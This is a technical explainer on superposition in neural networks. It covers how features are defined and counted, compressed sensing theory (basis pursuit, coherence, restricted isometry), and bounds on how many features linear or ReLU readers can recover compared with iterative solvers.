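The recovery condition allows any decoder, including the one that reads binary digits from a single number. Restricting decoders to linear maps excludes that decoder, but also much of what researchers mean by superposition. The pair stored as h = f₁ − f₂ has a packing degree of 2 with unrestricted decoders, but a packing degree of 0 with linear decoders if the tolerance is below 1/2. A linear probe can therefore fail to find a feature that is present.

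A natural compromise is to allow only the decoding that the next layer could do in one step, which is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. This is close to what people mean when they say that a feature is available to the network. Other choices are also defensible, since later layers can do more together than one layer can alone. The tolerance for reconstruction error is partly arbitrary too, because later layers may use a feature that they could only reconstruct roughly.

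Calling a weight matrix "superposed" is incomplete without specifying its inputs, because superposition depends on the inputs as much as on the decoder. At a tolerance of 0.05, the pair h = f₁ − f₂ is in superposition if each feature is active on 4% of inputs but not if each is active on 6%, even though the weights are identical.

The score is also an average, so a decoder can pass while failing completely on rare inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) considers features that are either 0 or 1, where the decoder only has to identify which ones are active. With n features in m dimensions and suitable directions, this works for almost all random inputs with up to about m/log n active features, but the paper's guarantee for every possible input covers only up to about √m. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these limits are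 roughly 700 and 100 active features, ignoring constant factors.

### Two features that are always equal

Taken literally, the two conditions also count duplicate features as superposition. This objection comes from the wording of the definition, not from a published critique. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a layer with one dimension gives both the direction 1. The activation is h = f₁ + f₂ = 2f₁, so the linear decoder h/2 recovers both features perfectly, and their directions overlap completely. The features are therefore in linear superposition at every tolerance, with a packing degree of 2, even though the layer stores only one quantity. A thousand copies of the feature would give a packing degree of 1,000.

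Features that are nearly copies of each other can also cause this. Suppose two features are each active on 5% of inputs and differ on one input in a thousand, with each equally likely to be the active one. If they share a direction, h = 1 whenever they differ, and the decoder's best estimate is 0.5 for both. Each feature still scores about 0.995, even though the layer doesn't record which one is active when only one is.

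In another version, exactly one of three features is active at a time, as with indicators for the three possible values of a variable. If the features have the triangle's directions, taking the inner product of h with a feature's direction, multiplying by 2/3 and adding 1/3 gives exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions with a linear decoder and no error. But the third indicator is always 1 minus the sum of the other two, so h only has to store two independent quantities.

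A linear decoder reading m dimensions can recover more than m features perfectly only if some of the features are linear functions of the others. Its outputs are computed from m numbers, so they can vary in at most m independent directions, and the same must be true of any features they match exactly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* accepts this consequence and treats principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, as a form of superposition in which correlated features reinforce each other. This usage is reasonable for studying how related words are arranged, but unhelpful for showing that a network has stored more quantities than it has dimensions.

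Requiring the features to be independent would exclude the copies. Scherlis and colleagues use independence for a similar purpose. They say one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines features that vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data. But requiring independence would also exclude most of the cases of interest in language, including correlated words such as "December" and "Christmas".

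A smaller change to the definition is to count degrees of freedom instead of features. The rank of the features' covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, gives the number of directions in which they vary. It is 1 for the two equal features and 2 for the three indicators, so neither example exceeds its number of dimensions. But the rank is 2 even for the pair that differs once in a thousand inputs, so the count needs a threshold for ignoring small variation. Rank also doesn't account for nonlinear dependence. A feature that is active exactly when two independent features are both active adds 1 to the rank, even though those two features determine it. It would not increase a count based on entropy, which measures information in bits.

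The feature capacity that Scherlis and colleagues use does not solve the problem of defining superposition, because it depends only on the features' directions and not on how the features behave. Two equal features with the same direction get half a dimension each, which correctly adds up to one. But two independent features with opposite directions also get half a dimension each.

Shi and colleagues define another measure that handles these cases better, the superposition benefit. It compares a layer's reconstruction error with the lowest error possible at the same width when no directions overlap. Finding that lowest error in practice means choosing m features to keep and estimating the rest from them. For the equal features, one can keep the first and use its value for the second, so sharing a direction has no benefit. For the three indicators, one can keep two and calculate the third.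 For the pair that differs once in a thousand inputs, the benefit is only about 0.0005 out of a total variance of 0.095. For two independent features stored in opposite directions at p = 0.05, it is about 0.04 out of the same total.

The benefit still depends on the decoder and the inputs, and the binary-digit code still counts as beneficial unless we also limit precision. But measuring the benefit distinguishes sharing that saves space from sharing that only reflects redundant features.

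### Decodable, identified and used

Recovering a feature's value is only one of the things a researcher might claim about it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, in roughly increasing order of strength:

| Claim about a feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| Accessible | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to a set tolerance |
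| Identified | A method finds the feature's direction from activations, up to order, sign and scale |
| Substitutable | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| Used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| Explained | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

The definition of superposition concerns only whether features are accessible along known directions, and finding those directions is a separate problem. If "French" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, one can write every activation exactly as a sum along those two directions, or along the directions for French + dog and French − dog. Dictionary learning selects the original pair only because it assumes sparsity, and a French text with no dog needs one direction from the original pair but two from the alternative. Shi and colleagues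 report that such methods have guarantees under particular assumptions, and that in other settings an optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

A decoder may also read a feature that the network does not use. Decoders can read some functions of the input even from untrained networks with random weights. Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the activations and observing the effect. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons that responded to French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was only 0.2%.

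A model may use a feature even if disabling neurons that encode it has little effect, because other neurons may carry the same information. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa found neurons from which a probe could identify the word with about 85% accuracy, but not its sense. Replacing these neurons' activations with average values hardly changed the model's predictions. But a probe could identify the word about as well from randomly chosen neurons, so the model may have used the information in other neurons.

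## How does compressed sensing recover a sparse signal from few measurements?

Compressed sensing starts from the same formula as superposition, h = Wf. The signal f is an unknown list of n numbers, and each of the m entries of h is a measurement, a weighted sum of the numbers in f. The task is to recover f from h and W when m is smaller than n. At most k entries of f are nonzero, but we don't know which ones.

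The theory grew out of practical problems. A camera records millions of pixels and then throws most of the data away when it compresses the picture. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing* (2006), wanted to measure only the part worth keeping. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, began with a puzzle from medical imaging. They took a standard test image and kept only 512 samples along each of 22 lines in its Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Setting the missing values to zero gave a picture full of artefacts. When they instead chose the image that fitted the samples with the least total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, they recovered the original exactly. The original consists of regions of uniform brightness, so its brightness changes at only a few pixels.

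### When only one sparse signal fits

With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many lists of numbers fit the same measurements h. Suppose two of them, f and g, each have at most k nonzero entries. Then W(f − g) = 0, and f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then f − g must be zero, so f = g.

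The condition is also necessary. If some 2k columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse signals with the same h. In 2003 Donoho and Elad named the smallest number of dependent columns the "spark". If 2k is less than the spark, no other k-sparse signal has the same h.

The three directions at 120 degrees that stood for French, dog and question have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero. A sparse solution is therefore guaranteed to be unique only for k = 1. With two active entries allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give h = (0.5, 0.87). Forbidding negative values rules out the second, which is why the earlier decoder could recover two active features. But (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) still both give h = (0, 0), so the decoder can't distinguish all three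 features from none.

Since m dimensions hold at most m linearly independent directions, this guarantee cannot hold beyond k = m/2. Random matrices reach that limit. If the entries of W are independent draws from a normal distribution, every set of m columns is linearly independent with probability 1. With m = 100 and n = 200, no two signals with up to 50 nonzero entries then have the same measurements. If the guarantee only has to cover almost all signals, k can in principle be anything below m, as Candes and colleagues point out for Fourier measurements.

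Even when the answer is unique, it can be hard to find. The obvious method, trying every possible set of active entries, means checking about 10²⁷ sets when n = 200 and k = 20. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast for every W and h.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ| subject to Wf = h

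This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently even when it is large. A small case shows why it tends to give sparse answers. Let W have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let h = (1, 1). The two equations are f₁ + f₃ = 1 and f₂ + f₃ = 1, so the solutions are (1 − t, 1 − t, t) for any number t.

| t | Solution | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
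|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 | (−1/2, −1/2, 3/2) | 3 | 5/2 | 11/4 |

The sum of absolute values is 2|1 − t| + |t|. Between t = 0 and t = 1 it equals 2 − t, which falls, and above t = 1 it equals 3t − 2, which rises. Below t = 0 it is more than 2. The minimum is therefore at t = 1, and basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 1), the sparsest solution. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give t = 2/3, where every entry is nonzero, because small entries have even smaller squares and reducing them to zero barely lowers the sum.

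But the true signal might have been (1, 1, 0), which gives the same h. Basis pursuit would still return (0, 0, 1), which would be the wrong signal.

Basis pursuit recovers a signal f if every nonzero v with Wv = 0 has less than half of its size, measured as the sum of absolute values, on the active entries of f. This test works because any other solution has the form f + v. Moving from f to f + v lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the size of v on the active entries, and raises it by the size of v on the inactive ones. In the example, v is always a multiple of (1, 1, −1). The signal (0, 0, 1) passes the test because the third entry has only a third of v's size, while (1, 1, 0) fails because the first two entries have two thirds.

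The lengths of the columns matter too. If the third column were (0.3, 0.3) and h were also (0.3, 0.3), the sparsest solution would still be (0, 0, 1), with a sum of 1. But (0.3, 0.3, 0) has a sum of only 0.6, so basis pursuit would return that instead. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, recommend weighting the entries to correct for this. From here on, all columns have length 1.

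Orthogonal matching pursuit is a common alternative that builds the solution one column at a time. It picks the column that best matches h, finds the best fit to h using the columns chosen so far, and repeats the search on the part of h not yet fitted. Both methods require much more computation than a single network layer.

### What the overlaps between pairs guarantee

The spark is hard to compute, since it depends on all sets of columns. Coherence is much easier, because it depends only on pairs. It is the largest overlap between two different columns:

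μ = max |wᵢ·wⱼ| over all i ≠ j

A signal with at most k nonzero entries is the sparsest one that fits the measurements if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns of the measurement matrix. Under this condition, both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find the signal.

To prove the guarantee for basis pursuit, suppose Wv = 0 for some nonzero v. Taking the inner product with wᵢ shows that vᵢ must cancel the sum of the other entries, each multiplied by an overlap of at most μ. So |vᵢ| is at most μ times the total size of the other entries, which makes it at most μ/(1 + μ) of the total size of v. Any k entries together then make up at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total, which is below one half exactly when k < ½(1 + 1/μ). By the test for safe signals, basis pursuit then recovers every signal with at most k nonzero entries. For the 120-degree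 directions μ is 1/2, so the guarantee covers k = 1, in agreement with the spark.

How small can the coherence be? The overlap matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because W has only m rows, and this forces the squares of all the entries to add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining n(n − 1) entries gives the Welch bound:

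μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The 120-degree directions meet this bound exactly. When n is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/√m, so the coherence guarantee holds only up to about k = ½√m. In 10,000 dimensions, that is about 50 active features.

In practice, recovery works for signals with far more nonzero entries than coherence guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both methods on a random matrix with m = 100 and n = 200. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for k = 1. Even a matrix of this size that met the Welch bound would guarantee recovery only up to k = 7. In their tests, both methods recovered the signals with up to 26 nonzero entries.

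### Why nearly perpendicular directions are not enough

Explanations of superposition often appeal to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which N points can be mapped into on the order of log N dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Applying the lemma to n perpendicular directions gives n directions in m dimensions whose pairwise overlaps are all at most ε, with m of order log(n)/ε². For a fixed ε, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with m. In 10,000 dimensions, a hundred billion random directions will probably all have pairwise overlaps below 0.1.

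This covers only pairs of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of several. If 20 features are active at strength 1, overlaps of just under 0.1 could add up to an error of almost 2 in a readout whose true value is 0. Garg and colleagues prevent this with a stricter overlap limit of ε/k, but the number of dimensions needed then grows with k² instead of k.

A better decoder doesn't always rescue the situation, because sums of nearly perpendicular directions can coincide exactly. Take the four coordinate axes in four dimensions, together with these four directions:

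½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The four directions within each group are perpendicular to each other, and each overlaps by ±½ with every direction in the other group. The first two axes add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), as do the first two directions in the list, so no decoder can determine from h which pair is active.

In 16,384 dimensions, the same construction gives 32,768 directions with overlaps of at most 1/128, only about 1.4 times the Welch bound. Yet some set of 128 axes has the same sum as 128 of the other directions, so two different signals with 128 nonzero entries give the same measurements. This is the smallest number at which that can happen, because when W consists of two groups like these, each with mutually perpendicular directions, no two signals with fewer than 1/μ = 128 nonzero entries give the same measurements.

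Some matrices with very low coherence fail when k reaches √m, so the square-root limit isn't just the result of a careless proof. To show that another matrix does better, one has to know something about how its columns behave in groups larger than pairs.

### The restricted isometry property

Candès and Tao introduced a condition of this kind, the restricted isometry property. A matrix W has it at sparsity k, with constant δₖ, if

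(1 − δₖ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δₖ)|f|²

for every f with at most k nonzero entries. Here |f| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If δₖ is small, W hardly changes the length of any k-sparse signal, and every group of k columns behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the matrix maps no nonzero signal with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, so different k-sparse signals always produce different measurements. The matrix W with 32,768 directions doesn't meet this condition at k = 128, because it maps the difference between the two colliding signals, which has 256 nonzero entries, to zero.

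Stronger versions of the condition also guarantee that basis pursuit works. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) proved in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* that it recovers every k-sparse signal exactly if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2. They also proved that if noise adds an error of length at most ε to the measurements, and basis pursuit only has to match h to within ε, then the recovered signal is within Cε of the true one. C is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5. No method can do fundamentally better, since even someone who knew which entries were active would typically end up with an error of about ε.

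Real signals are rarely exactly sparse, so the same paper covers signals with a few large entries and many small ones. For these signals, the error bound has an extra term equal to the total size of all entries outside the k largest, divided by √k and multiplied by a constant. The constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5. For example, ten thousand stray entries of 0.001 have a total size of 10, so for k = 100 they add about 8.8 to the bound. If the 100 largest entries all equal 1, the signal's length is only about 10, so the extra term alone is nearly as large as the signal. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

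### Why random measurements need so few dimensions

Random matrices satisfy the restricted isometry property for much larger k than coherence can guarantee, because their overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. For a typical group of k = 100 random directions in m = 10,000 dimensions, random matrix theory gives |Wf|² between about 0.81 and 1.21 times |f|², whatever the values of the 100 active entries. Without this cancellation, 99 typical overlaps of about 0.01 would add up to 0.99, enough to wipe out a signal almost completely.

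The property has to hold for every group of k columns. There are at most (en/k)ᵏ groups, where e ≈ 2.718, and the logarithm of this number is k(1 + log(n/k)). The probability that a random W badly distorts signals on any particular group falls exponentially with m. So once m is larger than some constant times k log(n/k), the probability that W badly distorts signals on even one group is tiny, and the same W almost certainly works for all k-sparse signals.

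The central result of compressed sensing is that basis pursuit can recover every k-sparse signal exactly when the number of measurements, m, is of order k log(n/k). This number grows nearly linearly with k but only logarithmically with n, the total number of features. Candes and Tao (2006), in *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a small number of random measurements is also enough for signals that are only approximately sparse. Donoho found that about k log n fixed measurements do roughly as well as knowing the k largest entries of the signal, and that choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones would scarcely help.

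For random matrices with n much larger than m, Bruckstein and colleagues give a sharper threshold. Basis pursuit recovers most k-sparse signals if m is above about 2k log(n/m), using natural logarithms, and fails on most of them if m is below it. The different guarantees are far apart for a million features with 20 active:

| Guarantee for n = 1,000,000 and k = 20 | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Only one 20-sparse signal fits h, for random W | 40 |
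| Basis pursuit recovers most 20-sparse signals, for random W | about 320 |
| Coherence guarantees recovery, if W meets the Welch bound | about 1,520 |
| Coherence guarantees recovery, for random W | roughly 75,000 |

The figure of 320 applies to most signals. Proofs that use the restricted isometry property cover every signal, but they require a larger multiple of k log(n/k), which seems well above what is necessary in practice.

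Even a large number of measurements can fail to recover a sparse signal if they are badly chosen. Candes and colleagues describe a signal made of evenly spaced spikes. If it has 10,000 entries with a spike at every hundredth one, its Fourier transform is also zero except at every hundredth frequency. Measuring the other 9,900 frequencies would give only zeros, even though the signal has just 100 nonzero entries. When the researchers chose m frequencies at random, basis pursuit recovered more than 90% of signals with up to m/8 nonzero entries, and more than half of those with up to m/4.

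It is also hard to confirm that a particular matrix has the restricted isometry property. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that this is NP-hard in general, so one can be almost certain that a random matrix has the property without being able to verify it. For a long time, explicit constructions were known to have the property only for k up to order √m. Bourgain and colleagues raised this limit slightly, to a power of m just above 1/2. In November 2026, Kümmerle's *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* raised the power to almost 2/3 and showed that this particular construction can go no further. Random matrices still do much better, since their k can be nearly proportional to m.

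## Which results of compressed sensing hold for neural networks?

A network layer and a compressed sensing device store values in the same way but read them back differently. Elhage and colleagues describe their toy model as solving a problem similar to compressed sensing with a much less powerful method, a single linear map followed by a ReLU. If two sparse feature lists give the same h, no decoder can distinguish them, so proofs that recovery is impossible still apply to networks. Proofs that recovery is possible may not apply, because they usually assume a solver such as basis pursuit, which a single layer can't run.

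Elhage and colleagues therefore use the theory to bound how much superposition their model can have. Recovering every k-sparse signal despite small errors in h takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. In the toy model about pn features are active at once, so m must be at least of order np log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to m. At p = 0.001 the limit is about 145 features per dimension, ignoring constants. Discussions of superposition often say that the number of features can be exponential in m, but this assumes that k stays fixed as n grows, so features must become rarer as more are added.

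### Where the comparison breaks down

Solvers work in many steps, whereas a layer applies only one matrix multiplication and one nonlinear function. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FISTA, a fast solver for a close relative of basis pursuit, typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input. Each step updates the estimates of all n features.

Compressed sensing theorems also mostly concern random matrices, while training chooses W to lower a loss. A trained W can drop unimportant features so that the network can recover the others more accurately, whereas compressed sensing treats every entry of the signal alike. Nothing guarantees that a trained W has the restricted isometry property, but Shi and colleagues point out that randomness is only one way to get it, so a trained matrix may have it too.

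Training adjusts the next layer's weights together with W, which matches them to the feature directions. A researcher studying the finished network, however, has to estimate those directions from activations before any theorem about reading them applies. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls the assumption that W is known unrealistic for neural representations.

A compressed sensing guarantee typically covers every combination of k active features, including combinations that no text would produce. Training minimises an average loss, so a network can fail on rare inputs and still have a low loss. The toy model also gives each feature a probability of being active instead of capping the number active at k, but this changes little when features are independent. With a million features and an average of 20 active, fewer than one input in 10,000 has more than 40 active.

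Finally, the next layer may not need to reconstruct f. A neuron that helps predict a question mark could add up dozens of weak cues without reading any of them accurately. Garg and colleagues observe that a layer makes only as many linear readouts as it has neurons, far fewer than the features it could in principle choose from. They take this as a sign that layers do more than extract individual features.

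### Reading with one linear map

Suppose the reader is a single fixed matrix V, with one reading vector vᵢ for each feature. Garg and colleagues let W and V be anything, but require every readout to be within ε of the true value for every f with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. They prove that the smallest width m that allows this satisfies

C₁ k² log(n/k) / log k ≤ m ≤ C₂ k² log n

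where C₁ and C₂ depend only on ε. The lower bound requires ε to be larger than √5·k^1.5/√n, which is 0.2 for a million features with 20 active.

For those values of n and k, k² log n is about 5,500, while k log(n/k), the figure for basis pursuit, is about 220. Both omit constant factors, which can be large. With ε = 1/2, the construction behind the upper bound needs about 88,000 dimensions.

That construction fills W with random entries of ±1/√m and reads each feature along its own direction. The overlap between two directions is an average of m random signs, and its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so if the width m is somewhat above 4 log n/μ², it is likely that no overlap exceeds μ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the combined interference from k features below ε.

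The lower bound is harder to prove because a network can still read features with overlapping directions cleanly along other vectors. Garg and colleagues give a striking example. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1 and two more vectors, a and b, that are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the cᵢ. Then let

wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b

Any two feature directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each feature's reading vector is almost perpendicular to that feature's direction. The linear readouts still work because vᵢ·wⱼ is close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. This would be impossible if all the vectors had lengths close to 1.

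The proof uses the matrix VᵀW instead of the overlap matrix WᵀW. The entry of VᵀW in row i and column j is the response of readout i to feature j. VᵀW has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.

1. No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features would give an error above ε in a readout that should be zero.
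2. A theorem of Alon from 2003 shows that an r-by-r table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is below the order of k² log r/log k, every group of r features must contain a pair with a response above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, shows that such pairs must then be common. With r = n/(4k + 1), there are enough of them to force some row to have 2k large entries, which step 1 rules out.

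The bound holds for every possible W and V, so training can't find weights that do better than it. A network can do better only if its task is easier, for example if it doesn't have to succeed on every sparse input.

### Adding a ReLU

Adding a ReLU to a linear decoder doesn't much reduce the width needed in the worst case. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, where the decoder only has to give a positive output when the feature is active. A linear map with a bias and any increasing activation function still needs a width of order k² log(n/k)/log k, provided k is below √n. An increasing function preserves order, so if the outputs separate active from inactive features, the linear readouts already did. This result extends the lower bound to the simplest nonlinear decoders, although Shi and colleagues describe the bound as not applying to decoders with additional nonlinear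 computation.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out exactly when ReLU(WᵀWf + b) detects the right features on every input with up to k active. Consider the readout for feature i. When the feature is inactive, k others can raise its readout by at most P, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. The bias has to cancel this. When the feature is active, k − 1 others can lower the readout by at most N, the combined size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps, and the output still has to be positive. A suitable bias exists exactly when

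P + N < |wᵢ|² for every feature i

Anyone with the overlap matrix can check this quickly, which is a real advantage over the restricted isometry property.

The best-known arrangements are equiangular tight frames. Their directions are unit vectors that cover all dimensions evenly, and every pair has the same absolute overlap μ, the smallest the Welch bound allows. P + N is then at most (2k − 1)μ, so detection works whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ). The coherence guarantee for basis pursuit has the same condition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for these frames, when n > m + 1, the ReLU reader works for no larger k. Basis pursuit often works for much larger k, and it recovers values as well as on/off states.

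In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions and every overlap is ±1/7, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 3. With a bias of −6/7, the reader still identified all six active features in one input. At that bias, six active features can never cause a false detection, but some combinations can hide an active feature. The triangle of French, dog and question has n = m + 1 and does better than the general formula. All its overlaps are negative, so P is zero, and a ReLU with no bias correctly detects up to two active features.

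Random directions have much weaker worst-case guarantees than an equiangular tight frame. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, such a frame would allow 50 active features, if one of that size exists. The corresponding theorem for random directions guarantees only four, with 90% probability, although the true limit could be far higher.

For random inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues let each feature be active independently with probability p and choose a bias that subtracts half the signal and the average interference. A readout is then correct as long as the remaining interference stays below 1/2. Contributions from different features mostly cancel, which is why the limit is of order m/log n instead of √m. For directions of length 1 that cover all dimensions evenly, every readout is correct with probability at least 1 − q if

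pn ≤ m(1/(8 log(2n/q)) − μ/6)

The constants also determine whether this formula allows more active features than the guarantee for every input. With a million features, 10,000 dimensions, overlaps at the Welch bound and q = 1%, the formula allows 49 active features on average, which is no better than the 50 guaranteed for every input. In a wider layer with 100,000 dimensions, it allows about 600, compared with a guarantee of about 167. Reading on/off values to within δ, instead of just detecting which features are on, reduces the allowed number to roughly δ² times its original value when μ is small.

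This proof bounds the interference before the ReLU acts, so a linear reader with a suitable bias also reads every feature fairly accurately on most inputs. The toy networks still stored extra features only when they had a ReLU, because their loss adds up squared errors over all features. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 20 of them are active at strength 1. A typical linear readout is off by only √(20/4,096), or about 0.07. But the squared errors add up to about 4,900, while reporting every feature as absent would give a total of 20. A ReLU with a threshold of 1/2 sets nearly all the false readings to zero, because the threshold is about seven times the typical error.

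The table compares the readers when 20 of a million features are active. The widths in the last column omit constants, so they indicate only how demanding each task is.

| Reader | What it has to do | Order of width | Width without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Keep errors below ε on every k-sparse input | k² log(n/k)/log k to k² log n | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Detect on/off features on every k-sparse input | the same | 1,400 to 5,500 |
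| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Detect on/off features on most random inputs | k log n | 280 |
| Basis pursuit | Recover exact values on every k-sparse input | k log(n/k) | 220 |

Much of the gap between one-pass readers and solvers therefore comes from requiring success on every input. For a network that only has to do well on average, k log n is probably the better guide. But the result for random inputs assumes independent features, and features of language tend to occur in groups. If features in the same group have positively overlapping directions, their interference adds up instead of cancelling. Training could avoid such overlaps or exploit them, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the network trained on Wikipedia words.

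### Features that are present but hard to read

Linear probes can fail to recover features even when those features enter the activations linearly. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million features, of which 100 are active, takes a width of about 920 dimensions with a solver and about 20,000 with a linear probe. A typical model width of 4,096 falls between the two, so on these figures a model could contain features that a solver would find but linear probes would miss.

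The figures omit constants, however, and the larger one comes from the worst-case bound. In a rough calculation for on/off features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe with a threshold of 1/2 would classify any given feature correctly on about 99.9% of inputs, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But probes for all million features would produce around 700 false detections per input, alongside the 100 features that are present. That is too many for the probes to give a reliable list of everything the layer represents.

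The experiments use artificial features, with values between 0 and 1 when active, and a random W. The task is to predict whether one chosen feature is above 0.5. In training, this feature appears only with features from one half of the list, and in the test only with features from the other half. A probe can do well in training by tracking the features that appear with the chosen one, and then fail in the test when those features change.

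Given the true W, FISTA recovered the feature values almost perfectly once the width passed a sharp threshold near 2k log(n/k). A classifier using the recovered values was right on about 97% of new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, FISTA could also learn W from the data. Its accuracy reached 88% after about 1,000 training inputs, compared with 68% for a linear probe.

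Linear readers trained on the true feature values did badly at recovering the whole list. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between their readouts and the true values was 0.07. The limited rank of the readouts explains most of this. If n independent features vary equally, linear readouts from m dimensions can account for at most a fraction m/n of their total variance. Here m was about 140, so even ideal linear readers would have had correlations of only about 0.12. Yet for the single chosen feature, the best linear readout was higher on an input where that feature exceeded 0.5 than on one where it didn't about 93% of the time.

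Sparse autoencoders, which also read in one pass but have to learn the directions, mostly reached correlations of 0.2 to 0.5. Barin Pacela and colleagues at first attribute this to the one-pass encoder, but their controlled test suggests that the learned directions are the main problem. When they kept the autoencoders' directions and replaced the encoder with FISTA, correlations stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4. FISTA with directions it had learned itself reached 0.75 to 0.95. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of units active, found good directions in small problems, but with 5,000 features neither it nor FISTA found them.

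The main obstacle in these experiments was finding W, which compressed sensing takes as given. The results show what an outside observer with a solver could recover under favourable conditions. The experiments didn't use a language model, and they don't show that real networks store features that only a solver can read.

### Can a network use a feature that needs a solver?

Such features would arguably be useless to the network. Elhage and colleagues favour linear representations partly because a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step. If recovering a feature takes hundreds of optimisation steps, the next layer can't respond to it reliably, so storing it doesn't lower the loss and training doesn't favour storing it. If this argument is right, the k log(n/k) scaling from compressed sensing overstates how many features a network can hold whenever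 reading them in one pass requires more width.

The argument is convincing for a single layer but weaker for a whole network. A step of a solver is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, which is close to what a layer computes. Barin Pacela and colleagues cite 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun in which a network trained to imitate a solver matched its quality in 10 to 20 layers, fewer than many language models have. But every layer of such a network holds an estimate for each feature. A model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically has 16,384 neurons per MLP layer, so it couldn't hold separate estimates for a million features. It might still decode a small group of features over several layers.

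The same feature may need a solver on some inputs and not on others. A linear readout may work well when 20 features are active and fail when 500 are. A network can benefit from reading a feature correctly on most of the inputs where that feature matters, even if only a solver could read it on the rest.

None of this work tests the argument directly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that models tend not to use nonlinear representations, but left the question open. They suggested training autoencoders with several layers on each side of a very narrow bottleneck and examining what the autoencoders store. Garg and colleagues left two-layer decoders to future work. In Barin Pacela and colleagues' experiments, the solver reads the activations from outside the network, and no later layer uses the features. To test the argument directly, an experimenter could find features that a solver can recover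 but a one-pass reader can't, change their values, and see whether the network's output changes. The experimenter would need to know the network's features and their directions in advance.

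## How is a program compiled into a transformer with known features?

Nobody has a list of a trained network's features to check an interpretation against, and nobody can infer one from the network's outputs alone, because different computations can produce the same outputs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with two programs that detect the letter a followed immediately by b. One applies a single rule to the pair of letters. The other computes "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b" separately and then combines them. The programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four a's and b's, so nobody could tell from the outputs whether a network has the two separate features.

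Looking inside a network may not show which algorithm it uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can match several sets of network components, and one set of components can match several algorithms. To create a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting and some by counting, and built a transformer from each.

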